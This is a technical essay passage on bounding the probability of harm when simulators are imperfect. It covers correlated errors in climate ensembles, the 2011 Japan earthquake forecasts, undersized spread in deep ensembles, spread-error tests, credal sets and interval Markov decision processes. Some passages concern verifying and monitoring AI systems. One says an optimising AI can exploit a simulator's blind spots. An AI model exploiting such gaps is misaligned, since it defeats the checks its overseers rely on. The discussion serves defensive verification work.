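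One proposed way to estimate r from real errors is to tune each model to data up to 1980, run it forward to 2010, and compare the result with what happened. Modellers would then repeat this with data up to 1985, 1990 and so on. For forecasts 15 years ahead, this would provide only four tests, too few to estimate the correlations well.

The assumed correlation can decide whether a forecast is worth using. Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, apply a standard statistical criterion to forecasts of UK winter rainfall from 14 models: the predicted average change is worth using only if it is at least 0.455 times the spread. With a correlation of 0.75, the forecasts don't meet this criterion until about 2025, and before then it is better to assume no change. The calculation also assumes that an infinite population of models would be right on average,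 which Jewson and Hawkins call perhaps somewhat optimistic.

### A range that can only grow

Stainforth and colleagues go further and reject using such ensembles to get probabilities. They ran 408 versions of one climate model with different parameter settings. When carbon dioxide doubled, the simulated change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% decrease to a 20% increase. They call a range like this a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". Modellers have explored only some of the possible settings and structures, so they should expect further experiments to widen it.

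Stainforth and colleagues consider it futile to give more weight to the models that best reproduce the recent climate as long as every model is far from reality. Many researchers hope to narrow the range this way. Suppose one model's average differs from the observations by five standard errors and another's by seven. A weighting formula will strongly favour the first, but the sensible conclusion is that neither is realistic. The same problem arose in their ensemble. When they tested whether each version had the same average as the observations for Mediterranean winters, no version achieved a significance level above 0.0002.

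Part of their case has weakened since 2007. They wrote that nobody could check climate models against data that the modellers had not already used. Simpson and colleagues argue that the signal of climate change is now strong enough, and the record long enough, to compare simulated and observed trends directly. The satellite record now covers more than 45 years. Such comparisons show which trends the models reproduce, although models that reproduce past trends may still be wrong about a warmer climate.

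A verifier can use a lower bound on the range to challenge a claim of safety, but not to confirm one. If someone claims that the probability of harm is at most 1% and a credible model gives 10%, they have to explain why that model is wrong. But if every model gives less than 1%, the real probability may still be higher. Stainforth and colleagues think planners can still use the range as a set of possibilities to prepare for, without attaching probabilities to them.

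### How the IPCC treats model ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has never simply reported the spread of the models as the uncertainty in global warming. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC gave a "likely" range (a probability of at least 66%) for warming by the end of the century that ran from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it. Jewson and Hawkins note that the assessment included ranges wider than the spread of the models.

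In 2013 the IPCC took the range that contained the middle 90% of the models and called it only "likely". If the errors are normally distributed and "likely" means a probability of exactly 66%, this is the same as making the standard deviation 1.7 times as large. In Jewson and Hawkins's formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The IPCC based this choice on expert judgement about what the models might be missing, and did not calculate a correlation.

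The IPCC's latest assessment, from 2021, uses more evidence from outside the models. The newest models gave values from 1.8 to 5.6°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. The IPCC combined several lines of evidence, including measured warming and ancient climates, to reach a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, meaning a probability of at least 90%. It then used this range and the observed warming to constrain projections of global temperature. The constrained projections had a narrower range than the raw model projections, mainly because some models warm too fast.

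Narrowing a range this way is reasonable when the outside evidence is good, as it is for global temperature. Doing so is much harder for regional rainfall or rare extremes. For sea level, the 2021 assessment gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists have a poor understanding of some processes that could destabilise ice sheets. It did not assign a probability to that outcome.

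### Extreme heat in western Europe

Western Europe's hottest days have warmed faster than in almost all model simulations. Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues (2023), in *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated*, studied the hottest day of each summer from 1950 to 2022 in a region that covers much of France, Germany and the Low Countries. That day became 3.4°C hotter for every degree of global warming (uncertainty range 2.4 to 4.3°C). Only four of 273 simulations, from three of the 36 models, had a larger trend. One of those three models greatly overestimated the warming of average summer days, so it probably matched the extremes for the wrong reason.

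They then estimated how much of the trend came from changing winds. They replaced each day's temperature with that of another day with a similar wind pattern, after adjusting for global warming. Any remaining trend had to come from changes in how often each pattern occurred. This wind-driven trend was about 0.8°C per degree of global warming, mostly because winds from the south had become more common. None of the 170 simulations with suitable data had a wind-driven trend that large. If the runs were independent, the calculation for harmless runs would put the probability of such a trend below about 1.8% with 95% confidence. But three models supplied 101 of the 170 runs, so the evidence about models in general is weaker than 170 independent runs would provide.

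The mismatch does not prove that the models are wrong, because we have only one history of the real climate, and it may have been an unlikely one. Western Europe also has the highest trend of any region its size, and a search of the whole globe will find some large mismatches by chance. Vautard and colleagues corrected for this, and the mismatch in the hottest days remained significant, though the one in average summer maximum temperatures did not. They conclude that the models underestimate how winds respond to global warming, how much winds vary naturally over long periods, or both. If the models underestimate the response, their projections of future heat are too low.

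Newer work has confirmed the trend without settling the cause. Noest, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *The role of atmospheric circulation changes*, repeated the analysis with data to 2023 and found 3.3°C per degree of global warming. Douville, Roehrig and Nabat (2025) gave an atmospheric model the observed sea temperatures, and it still warmed western Europe too little. They corrected this by nudging the model's winds towards the observed ones. This confirms that the winds matter, but not whether the simulated winds are wrong or the real ones arose by chance. Schumacher, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Exacerbated summer European warming not captured by climate models*, point to an omission shared by some models, which leave out long-term changes in aerosols, the small airborne particles that reflect sunlight. European air has become cleaner since the 1980s, so these models miss some of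 the warming.

A correct average can also hide regional errors. Huntingford, Ye and Osprey (2026), in *Increase in European summer heatwaves driven by greenhouse gases*, found that the mean of seven models closely matched the observed increase in heatwave days over Europe as a whole, about 2.5 days per decade from 1980 to 2020. But the mean underestimated the increase in southern and eastern Europe, and the trend towards heatwave-producing weather patterns was much weaker in the models than in the observations.

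When models and observations disagree, the problem is sometimes in the observations. Simpson and colleagues describe an apparent conflict over winter cold extremes in the northern hemisphere. Earlier studies found that these extremes had increased, while the models showed a decline. The conflict disappeared when researchers accounted for changes in where and when measurements were taken.

### The earthquake off north-east Japan

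A shared assumption can also exclude an event entirely. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan caused a tsunami that left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. A Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had divided the sea floor off this coast into eight regions and published estimates of the size and 30-year probability of large earthquakes in each. Off Miyagi, close to where the 2011 earthquake began, it gave a 99% probability of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5. The largest earthquake it considered anywhere along the coast was about magnitude 8.2, and a magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as that.

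The forecasters had assumed that most earthquakes would stay within one region and that none would break more than two. In 2011 the fault broke across several regions, along about 500 kilometres. Seismologists often represent their uncertainty with a *logic tree*, in which each branch is a hazard model with its own weight. If no branch allows an earthquake above magnitude 8.2, the weighted probability of a 9.0 is zero, regardless of the number of branches or their weights.

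The limit had scientific support. In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori had linked the largest earthquakes to places where young sea floor slides quickly under a continent, and the sea floor off Japan is old. The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 undermined this theory, and in 2008 Robert McCaffrey argued that the historical record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake at any boundary where one plate slides under another. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami had carried far inland near Sendai in 869, although in a reconstruction published in 2008 the earthquake that caused it had a magnitude of only about 8.4.

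Besides the magnitude limit, there was a second failure. TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, based its defences on a set of models that left out one that was within the official limit and showed the danger. TEPCO had assessed the highest likely tsunami at about 6 metres, but the one that came in 2011 was about 14 to 15 metres high. In 2008 its engineers had modelled an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 off Fukushima, like one that occurred farther north in 1896, and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO had not raised the plant's defences to match by 2011.

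### Where more models help

Multi-model ensembles are still useful. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the mean of five models has a typical error 23% smaller than a single model's. Adding more models can never reduce it by more than 29%, so the first few bring most of the benefit. An ensemble's forecasts can therefore be better than a single model's and still be much less accurate than the ensemble implies.

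Doblas-Reyes and colleagues compared seasonal forecasts from multi-model, perturbed-parameter and random-disturbance ensembles, using nine runs of each to keep the comparison fair. Significant differences in skill were typically between 5 and 20%. The multi-model ensemble did best for forecasts less than five months ahead, but the perturbed-parameter ensemble was more often better at longer range. The full set of 45 runs beat all the others, though at longer range this was mainly because it was larger. These are moderate gains in average skill on events that forecasters could check, and they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

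A second model can also reveal that the first was too narrow. Noest and colleagues compared the observed trend in the hottest spring days from 1950 to 2014 with simulations from two models. None of the 55 runs of the British model HadGEM3 reached the observed trend, but 10 of the 50 runs of the Japanese model MIROC6 did. A verifier with only HadGEM3 would have calculated an upper limit of about 5% on the probability of a trend that MIROC6 reached in a fifth of its runs. The limit therefore depended on the choice of model, though the comparison doesn't show which model is right.

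Combining models helps most when they are built differently enough to have errors in different places. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) compares conventional atmospheric models with newer ones that learn partly or entirely from data. As a group, the conventional models captured the rise in heat extremes over western Europe and the south-western United States but overestimated it in the Midwest. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, captured the trends in western Europe and the Midwest but underestimated the one in the south-west. Mixing the two kinds should therefore lower the correlation between errors. An ensemble of only learned models would have a new shared source of error, because many of them train on the same ERA5 reconstruction of past weather.

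Statisticians have also built methods that account for the dependence between models. Huang and colleagues treat each climate model as a departure from a consensus and use the models' output to estimate how closely the departures of any two are related. Near-copies count for less than they would in a simple average. For 2070 to 2100, their method gave a mean temperature 0.8°C below the simple average for central North America and 0.5°C above it for East Asia. Their 90% ranges were 3 to 6°C wide, so these shifts are small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that weighting models by their past performance often does worse than weighting them all equally.

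The method of Huang and colleagues still needs an assumption about the error that all the models share. It treats the real climate as another departure from the consensus, and κ is the ratio of that departure's variance to a typical model's. If κ is 1, the real climate differs from the consensus about as much as an ordinary model does. If κ is 4, the typical difference is twice as large. Huang and colleagues report that their data cannot determine κ, and they set it to 1 for lack of better knowledge. Adding more models cannot provide the missing information, but measurements of the real system can provide some of it, through a discrepancy term or a conformal correction.

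## Does ensemble spread at least show where the simulator is wrong?

Ensemble spread is how much the members of an ensemble differ from one another, often measured by their standard deviation. It doesn't reflect errors that all the members share, as happens with climate models, but it might still be larger where the simulator is less accurate. If so, a verifier could trust the simulator where the members agree and be careful elsewhere.

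To show where the simulator is wrong, spread only has to rank cases by their likely error, which is easier than showing how large the error is. Suppose a river forecast is wrong by 10, 20 and 30 centimetres on three days, and the spread on those days is 1, 2 and 3 centimetres. The rank correlation between spread and error, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, is 1, even though every error is ten times the spread.

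A harm bound depends on the size of the error, so understating the error can make a serious danger look negligible, as in the earlier flood-wall example.

### Why spread cannot limit the error

Suppose that M members forecast the values x₁ to x_M, their mean is x̄, and the true value is y. Then

average of (xᵢ − y)² = (x̄ − y)² + average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The last term is the squared spread, which can be calculated from the ensemble alone. (x̄ − y)² is the squared error of the ensemble mean, and calculating it requires the true value. The spread therefore sets a minimum on the members' typical error, since forecasts that are far apart cannot all be right, but no maximum, because the members can agree closely however far x̄ is from y. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive a similar split for a wide class of scoring rules, in which the common measures of uncertainty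 can be computed from the models alone but the term that compares the average model with reality cannot.

The usual ensemble in machine learning is a *deep ensemble*, a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls it the de facto gold standard and reports that it beats approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, so any weakness in its spread is not due to choosing an unusually poor method.

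According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the spread of a deep ensemble captures the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. It can miss errors that the networks share, as an example in *Position* (2025) shows. The networks in that example had a built-in bias toward simple functions, which kept them from learning the true function in one region of an artificial dataset. They all made much the same error there, so their spread stayed low. The method also attributed the error to noise in the data, although that region had almost none.

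### A learned simulator of a walking robot

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both uses of spread on the Robotic World Model, a simulator of a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter had built it by training a neural network on recordings of the robot's movements. In a follow-up, they used it to train a policy, the rule that chooses the robot's actions. They ran five versions of the predictor together and subtracted the disagreement among the five from the policy's reward, to keep the policy away from situations that the simulator predicts badly.

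Singh compared the released simulator with ten 20-second recordings. Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Errors tend to grow with time, so counting the steps would also rank them fairly well, but disagreement ranked them better. However, the spread was far too small. If the errors were normally distributed and the spread were right, 68% of the true values would lie within one standard deviation of the forecast, but only 4.6% did. The spread would have had to be 31 times as large to reach 68%.

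One cause is that, in long forecasts, the released code averages the five members' predictions after every step and gives all five that average as the input for the next step. Their disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only that step, while the error has built up over all 100. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage (the share of true values inside the interval) rose from 4.6% to 33%.

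Another cause is that the five members share about 89% of their parameters. They have a common trunk, which summarises the robot's recent history, and each adds a small output layer. If the trunk loses information about the robot's state, no member has it, so they cannot disagree about it. Singh also trained ensembles of completely separate networks. On unseen recordings, with each member following its own predictions, three separate networks reached 48% coverage and five networks with a shared trunk reached 42%.

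Neither cause explains the whole gap. Coverage was only 16% after a single step, before error could build up, and even separate networks had larger one-step errors than their spread implied. Singh points out that if part of the one-step error comes from the form of the model, the spread between members can't be used to estimate that part.

Multiplying the spread by a single correction factor does not work for the released simulator, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh fitted a separate factor for each forecast length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth, much as conformal methods do. This restored the 68% coverage. But the interval of two standard deviations, which should contain 95% of the true values, contained only 84% at 100 steps, because large errors, which a harm bound depends on, were more common than in a normal distribution. On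 recordings that the models had not seen, the correction gave mixed results.

The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and one small dataset. Nobody knows which recordings the released simulator was trained on, so they may include some of the test data. Singh trained no policy, so the practical effect of the undersized spread is unknown. The original method was not presented as a way to get calibrated intervals, and if the spread is too small by a constant factor, users can compensate by giving the penalty more weight.

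The good ranking may not carry over to unfamiliar situations, where a verifier would need it most. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors well close to the training data but less well further away. An attempt to improve the ranking by accounting for each case's distance from the training data made it worse on environments held back for testing.

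### Spread and danger

How hard a case is to predict also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each moment, a planner used a learned simulator to try 50 sequences of actions and chose the one with the lowest cost. With no penalty for uncertainty, the robot collided in 26% of 200 trials. Penalizing disagreement between simulators raised this to 30%, and a heavier penalty raised it to 34%.

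The increase from 26% to 34% is 16 more collisions in 200 trials, which could be partly chance, but the penalty clearly didn't make the robot safer. Disagreement was high where the robot's sensor readings were ambiguous or the training data was sparse, and its correlation with closeness to a collision was only about 0.1. The penalty therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, some of which were narrow corridors with moving obstacles. When Wang instead penalised paths that passed close to an obstacle, collisions fell to 1%. This was one simulated task, and Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything and small changes have small effects.

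### Optimising against the simulator

The cases so far came from recordings or trials that nobody had chosen for their simulated results. Verifying an AI system is often harder, since the system or its trainers may have chosen its plan because it did well in the simulator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way can find and exploit the model's blind spots.

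Suppose there are 1,000 plans, each with a real probability of harm of 1%. The simulator estimates this correctly for 999 of them, but it leaves out the hazard in the last one and estimates one in a million. A randomly chosen plan has a one in 1,000 chance of being the misjudged one, but an optimiser that minimises simulated risk will choose it every time. The simulator's accuracy on typical plans is then almost irrelevant to the plan that the verifier has to assess.

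*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measured this effect in the design of genetic circuits. A genetic circuit is a set of genes that switch one another on and off so that a living cell carries out a logical operation, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are present. Designers build it from "gates" whose behaviour biologists have measured. Flynn listed all 21,362 combinations of three or four gates from five published collections, for two circuit layouts, and scored each with a simulator that needs little compute. The simulator calculates each circuit's average output and gives higher scores for a larger difference between "on" and "off".

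More detailed reference models then scored the same designs on how cleanly individual cells separate "on" from "off", how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and how fast it responds. Flynn defines *regret* as the quality lost, as measured by the reference, by choosing the simpler simulator's top-ranked design. Regret is 0 if that design is also the best under the reference and 1 if it is the worst. Across 72 combinations of circuit and reference, the average regret was 0.37, and regret was 0 in only six. For growth, the chosen design typically ranked near the middle, hardly better than a random choice, because the simpler simulator doesn't represent the load that a circuit puts on the cell.

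More optimisation made the choice worse when the cheap simulator and the growth model disagreed about which design was best. Flynn had language models propose designs and revise them after seeing the simulator's score. Average regret rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. In a control experiment, Flynn scored the same selected designs against two references. Against the growth model, which rated the simulator's top-scoring design as poor, regret rose from 0.56 to 0.67 as the optimisation went on. Against a reference that had the same best design as the simulator, regret fell from 0.31 to 0.20. Optimisation therefore does damage when it leads to designs that the simulator wrongly scores highly. The more capable of two language models found the exact design the simulator scored highest more often, in 86% of runs compared with 60%, and ended with slightly higher regret.

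Ensemble spread gave little warning of this. Flynn varied the simpler simulator's parameters and compared the spread of each design's scores with its regret, which is how far the design fell short of the best one under the reference. The median absolute rank correlation was only 0.094. Flynn then tried cautious selection rules, such as preferring designs that did well even under the least favourable parameter values. Of 608 such selections, 61 reduced the regret, 137 increased it and 410 left it unchanged. In the largest collection of gates, these rules never changed the regret because the same design scored highest under every ensemble member. Varying the parameters of a model that leaves out growth does not show which designs stop the cell from growing. Flynn notes that an ensemble with different model structures might do better.

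Running the reference model on the most promising designs helped much more. One rule spends about a third of a fixed budget on re-scoring the simulator's top designs with the reference model, then picks the best of them. Its average regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, was 0.016, compared with 0.305 for trusting the simulator alone and 0.034 for spending the whole budget on the reference model. The rule beat the simulator alone in 330 of 360 cases. Flynn chose the budget share using the same data, so the rule may do less well elsewhere. Re-scoring only the top designs is also a poor way to measure the simulator's error, because it underestimated the regret in Flynn's tests.

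The reference is itself a model that combines laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody compared its predictions with complete circuits in living cells. It also includes growth, which the simulator was not designed to predict, so some of the regret comes from that omission rather than from errors in the simulator's equations. For a verifier, the two have much the same effect, because a simulator that leaves out a type of harm cannot reveal it. The exact values also call for caution, since the highest regret fell from 0.999 to 0.12 when Flynn also counted the different orders in which the same gates can be arranged.

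### The spread-error test

Weather forecasters can compare spread with real errors every day. In a reliable ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member. If each member varies around a common centre with variance s², so does the truth, and the mean of n members varies around it with variance s²/n. The average squared error of the ensemble mean should therefore be

s² + s²/n = s²(n + 1)/n.

The *spread-error test* checks whether an ensemble's spread matches its actual error over many forecasts. If the error is larger than the spread implies, forecasters usually call the ensemble "underdispersed" and try to widen it. Because the test uses real outcomes, it can detect errors that all the members share.

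In *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (2025), Dirkson and Buehner, who work at Canada's environment ministry, argue that forecasting centres rely too heavily on this test. A reliable ensemble must pass it, but an unreliable one can pass too. They show that the expected difference between the two sides of the test is

−(mean bias)² + (variance bias) − 2 × (covariance bias).

The mean bias is the difference between the long-run averages of the forecasts and the real weather. The variance bias is how much more a single member varies over the season than the real weather does. The covariance bias is how much more closely the members follow one another than they follow reality. The ensemble passes whenever the three terms sum to zero, even if none is zero.

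In one of their artificial examples, the weather has a variance of 1 and each member has a variance of 0.6, so the variance bias is −0.4. The covariance is 0.5 between two members and 0.7 between a member and the truth, so the covariance bias is −0.2. With no mean bias, the sum is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. The ensemble also passes another common test, in which the truth should fall equally often between each pair of neighbouring members.

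These forecasts are still badly wrong about extremes. An event that happens 5% of the time gets an average forecast probability of about 1.7%, because the members don't vary enough. The error is worse on the days that matter most. With the same variances and covariances, when the mean of a large ensemble is 1.2, about 8% of the members exceed the event's threshold, but the event happens about 60% of the time. A harm bound of 8% on those days would be far too low, even though the spread matched the error exactly over the whole record.

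The test can also suggest the wrong repair. In another example, every member swings twice as far from the average as the real weather does. The squared spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1, so the ensemble looks too narrow. The correct repair is to halve each member's departure from the average, which reduces both numbers to 0.1. A forecaster who instead adds random noise to widen the spread will pass the test, but the members, which already varied too much, will vary even more.

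Dirkson and Buehner found a similar cancellation in Canada's operational forecasts. For summer temperatures five days ahead over the south-eastern United States, the spread appeared right once they removed the average bias, although the members varied too much over the season. These forecasts gave extreme warmth too high a probability, so a harm bound for heat would have been too cautious there. They propose finding such faults by measuring the bias in the mean, the variance and the correlations separately. Comparing an event's forecast probability with how often it happens also reveals the problem, but this requires a long record if the event is very rare.

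How well spread ranks forecasts by error also varies by region. Rupp and colleagues examined European forecasts several weeks ahead in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*. Changes in spread gave useful information about changes in error in northern Europe, but little or none in eastern Canada, even with 100 ensemble members.

### What a verifier can do with low spread

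Low spread shows that the uncertainty the verifier sampled makes little difference to the forecast. If the members differ only in their parameters, for example, measuring those parameters more precisely will hardly change the result. High spread is stronger evidence about simulator error, because it shows that at least some members are wrong. A system that monitors an AI while it runs could reasonably switch to a backup when its simulators disagree, but it should not let the AI continue just because they agree.

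If past outcomes show that spread ranks errors well in similar cases, a verifier can use it to decide which cases to check first. The verifier should still check some low-spread cases, because errors that all the members share may not show up in the spread. If a verifier picks 300 low-spread cases at random, compares each with reality and finds no large error, the formula for harmless runs gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such cases have one. Low spread may be why the errors were rare, but the confidence comes entirely from the 300 comparisons and does not extend to plans that an optimiser picks afterwards.

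## What does a bound over a set of distributions guarantee?

A verifier who doesn't trust any single probability distribution can use a set of them, called a credal set, and report the highest probability of harm that any distribution in the set gives. This is the basic idea of imprecise probability, and the standard work on it is Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A credal set is usually closed and convex, which means that it contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members. An event's *upper probability* is the highest probability that any member gives it, and its *lower probability* is the lowest. The upper probability of harm always equals one minus the lower probability of no harm.

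### What a single average hides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to show why sets of probabilities, called credal sets, are needed. The first coin landed heads in about fifty of a hundred tosses. The second may be biased, and nobody has tossed it. A person who must give one number for the probability of heads will probably give 50% for both coins, although the evidence about them is very different. With credal sets, the person can give 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second.

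The difference matters for harm bounds. Suppose long testing shows that one kind of pump fails in 1% of missions. Pumps of a second kind all come from one of two factories, but nobody knows which. The first factory's pumps never fail, and the second's fail in 2% of missions. If the verifier gives the factories equal weight, the average failure probability for the second kind is also 1%. Over 1,000 missions, however, the first kind will fail about 10 times, while the second will fail either never or about 20 times. A credal set gives the second kind an upper probability of failure of 2%.

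Defenders of single distributions reply that a single distribution can represent this difference too. One failure would hardly change the estimate for the tested pump but would raise the estimate for the other pump to 2%. This is correct, but until a pump fails, the verifier still reports 1%, which is not an upper limit on the real failure rate.

Using a set of distributions also avoids the arbitrary choice between sampling the fall speed of ice in clouds uniformly and sampling its inverse uniformly. The set of all distributions over the possible speeds is the same whichever quantity is used. But this set gives any narrower range of speeds a lower probability of 0% and an upper probability of 100%, so it expresses complete ignorance and gives no useful bound.

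Walley interpreted these probabilities as prices. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains that, in Walley's theory, a person's lower probability for harm is the most they would pay for a ticket worth £1 if harm occurs. Their upper probability is the least they would accept to sell one. At prices in between, they may decline to trade. Someone who would pay 30p for a ticket on harm and 80p for a ticket on no harm would spend £1.10 to receive exactly £1. Walley's main requirement, *coherence*, rules out such losses and some subtler inconsistencies. Buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of distributions. Miranda distinguishes this internal consistency from agreement with the evidence. Coherent prices can still be wrong about the world, so coherence alone does not make a harm bound sound.

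### When the upper probability is a sound bound

Write K for the credal set, H for the harm event and P* for the real distribution. Then

if P* is in K, P*(H) ≤ the highest P(H) over all P in K.

The bound follows because the highest value in a set is at least as high as the value for any member. The verifier doesn't need to know which member is correct or how likely each one is. If the verifier is 99% confident that K contains P*, the bound holds with at least 99% confidence. Infra-Bayesianism, a newer theory of learning, applies the same worst-case reasoning to decisions.

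Suppose a tunnel floods only if its main pump and its backup both fail, and their measured failure rates are 1% and 2%. If the failures are independent, the probability of a flood is 0.02%. If nobody knows how the failures are related, K should contain every joint distribution with those two failure rates. The probability of a flood can then be anything from 0 to 1%, because the pumps can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails. The upper probability of 1% is 50 times the figure for independent pumps, and two pumps that share a power supply could come close to it.

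If P* is outside K, the theorem implies nothing about the real probability of harm. The bound still holds if at least one member of K gives harm a probability at least as high as the real one. A set of deliberately pessimistic distributions can therefore give a valid bound even if every one of them is wrong. But unless someone shows that at least one is pessimistic enough, the real probability may exceed the bound by any amount.

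A natural first attempt at K is to take the ensemble members P₁ to Pₙ and all their mixtures, meaning weighted averages with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one. For any such mixture,

w₁P₁(H) + … + wₙPₙ(H) ≤ the highest Pᵢ(H).

A mixture's probability for an event is at most the highest probability that any member gives it, and the two are equal when all the weight is on that member. The upper probability over all mixtures is therefore the highest member's probability. Miranda notes more generally that adding all mixtures of a set's members to the set leaves its upper and lower probabilities unchanged.

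Taking the highest value is still much more cautious than averaging. If 19 simulators give harm a probability of 0.1% and one gives 10%, the equally weighted average is about 0.6% and the upper probability is 10%. For the two climate models that disagreed about hot spring days, the verifier would have reported MIROC6's one run in five instead of HadGEM3's zero. But if every simulator leaves out the same hazard, as the Japanese earthquake forecasts did, every mixture of them leaves it out too.

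To cover an error that all the simulators share, the set K must contain distributions that none of them produced. K can, for example, include every distribution within a stated distance of one simulator's distribution, or allow each step of the model a range of probabilities.

### Interval Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is a model of a system that moves between states in steps. At each step, a controller chooses an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. In an interval Markov decision process, the verifier specifies only an interval for each of these probabilities. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build these models for continuous systems such as drones. They divide the possible positions and speeds into a finite number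 of regions, treat each region as a state, and bound the probability of moving from one region to another.

The intervals for a given state and action define a credal set, because many combinations of probabilities fit inside them and add up to one. To find the worst case, the verifier imagines an adversary, often called "nature", who picks the combination that makes harm most likely. The calculation is *robust value iteration*. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching harm within k steps from state s. Start with V₀ = 1 in the harm states and 0 everywhere else. Harm states keep the value 1, and every other state gets

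V_{k+1}(s) = min over actions, max over allowed p, of Σ p(s′)V_k(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The controller takes the minimum, and the adversary takes the maximum. If the controller's rule for choosing actions is fixed, the minimum drops out and the result is a bound for that controller.

The adversary's choice at a single step is easy to calculate. Suppose a machine in good condition can next be in an accident, worn, or still in good condition, with intervals of [0.01, 0.03], [0.10, 0.30] and [0.60, 0.96]. The worst-case probability of a later accident is 20% from the worn state and 5% from the good one. The verifier first gives each outcome its lower limit, which uses up 0.71. The remaining 0.29 goes to the most dangerous outcomes first. The accident takes 0.02 and reaches its upper limit, wear takes 0.20 and reaches its own, and the last 0.07 goes to good condition.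 The worst-case probability of an accident is then

0.03 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.67 × 0.05 ≈ 12.4%.

With the midpoints of the intervals, it would be 9.9%.

The difference grows over many steps. If a system has one working state and a probability of harm per step somewhere in [0.01, 0.03], the adversary always picks 0.03, so the worst-case probability of harm is 3% after one step, 5.9% after two, 8.7% after three and 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3%, after ten. Using the midpoint of 0.02 gives 18.3% after ten steps. Treating the per-step probability as an unknown constant and averaging the ten-step result evenly over the interval gives 18.2%. If the real value is 0.03, both figures are about eight percentage points too low.

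The adversary may also choose a different value at every step, based on the whole history. The bound of 26.3% therefore still holds if the real probability changes with the weather or depends on earlier events, as long as it stays within the interval. A simulator with one fixed probability per step does not give this guarantee. The calculation is also practical for fairly large models. Bahmani and colleagues ran their version on drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

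### Learning the intervals from data

The guarantee depends on where the intervals come from. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to learn them. For each pair of state and action, the verifier counts how often the pair occurred and how often each next state followed. The Clopper–Pearson formula for binomial data turns these counts into an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. A pair that never occurred gets the interval [0, 1].

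All the intervals have to be right at once, so the verifier divides the permitted chance of error among them. For 99.9% confidence in a model with 1,000 unknown probabilities, each interval can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. With at least 99.9% confidence, the real process then lies inside the model, so the real probability of harm lies within the resulting bound.

This division only roughly doubles the upper limit for an outcome that never occurred in n trials, from about 7.6/n with one unknown probability to about 14.5/n with 1,000. Spreading the data over all the states and actions raises the limits more, because it leaves few trials for each.

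Using intervals adds no evidence beyond what is in the data. Suppose a system with a single working state completes 3,000 steps without harm. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the probability of harm is one in 1,000 per step, which gives a worst case of 63% for a mission of 1,000 steps. Treating the same record as three harmless missions and applying the formula for harmless runs also gives 63%. The method has an advantage in larger models, where missions that take different routes pass through the same states and add to the same counts.

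The counts also have to come from the real system. If the verifier takes them from a simulator, the learned intervals contain the simulator's probabilities, and the result is again a bound on p_sim.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A common objection to worst-case bounds is that they are often too high to be useful. In one of Schnitzer and colleagues' tests, a simulated Mars rover collects samples and returns home while communicating with its controller over two unreliable satellite channels. After 100,000 recorded runs, separate intervals placed the probability of success only between 0 and 79.7%, so a verifier could not have ruled out that the rover was certain to fail.

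The bound was so wide partly because separate intervals let the adversary choose impossible combinations. In the model, the rover's chance of receiving a message at each place is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The coefficients v₁ and v₂ are known and vary from place to place, but the unknown channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are the same everywhere. An adversary with separate intervals can still assume that a channel is bad in one place and good in another.

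Schnitzer and colleagues use the shared numbers to narrow the intervals. Suppose the data show that θ₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9, and that the average of θ₁ and θ₂, which applies at a second place, is between 0.6 and 0.7. Then θ₂ must be between 0.3 and 0.6. If messages at a third place depend only on θ₂, the verifier has an interval for that place without sending the rover there.

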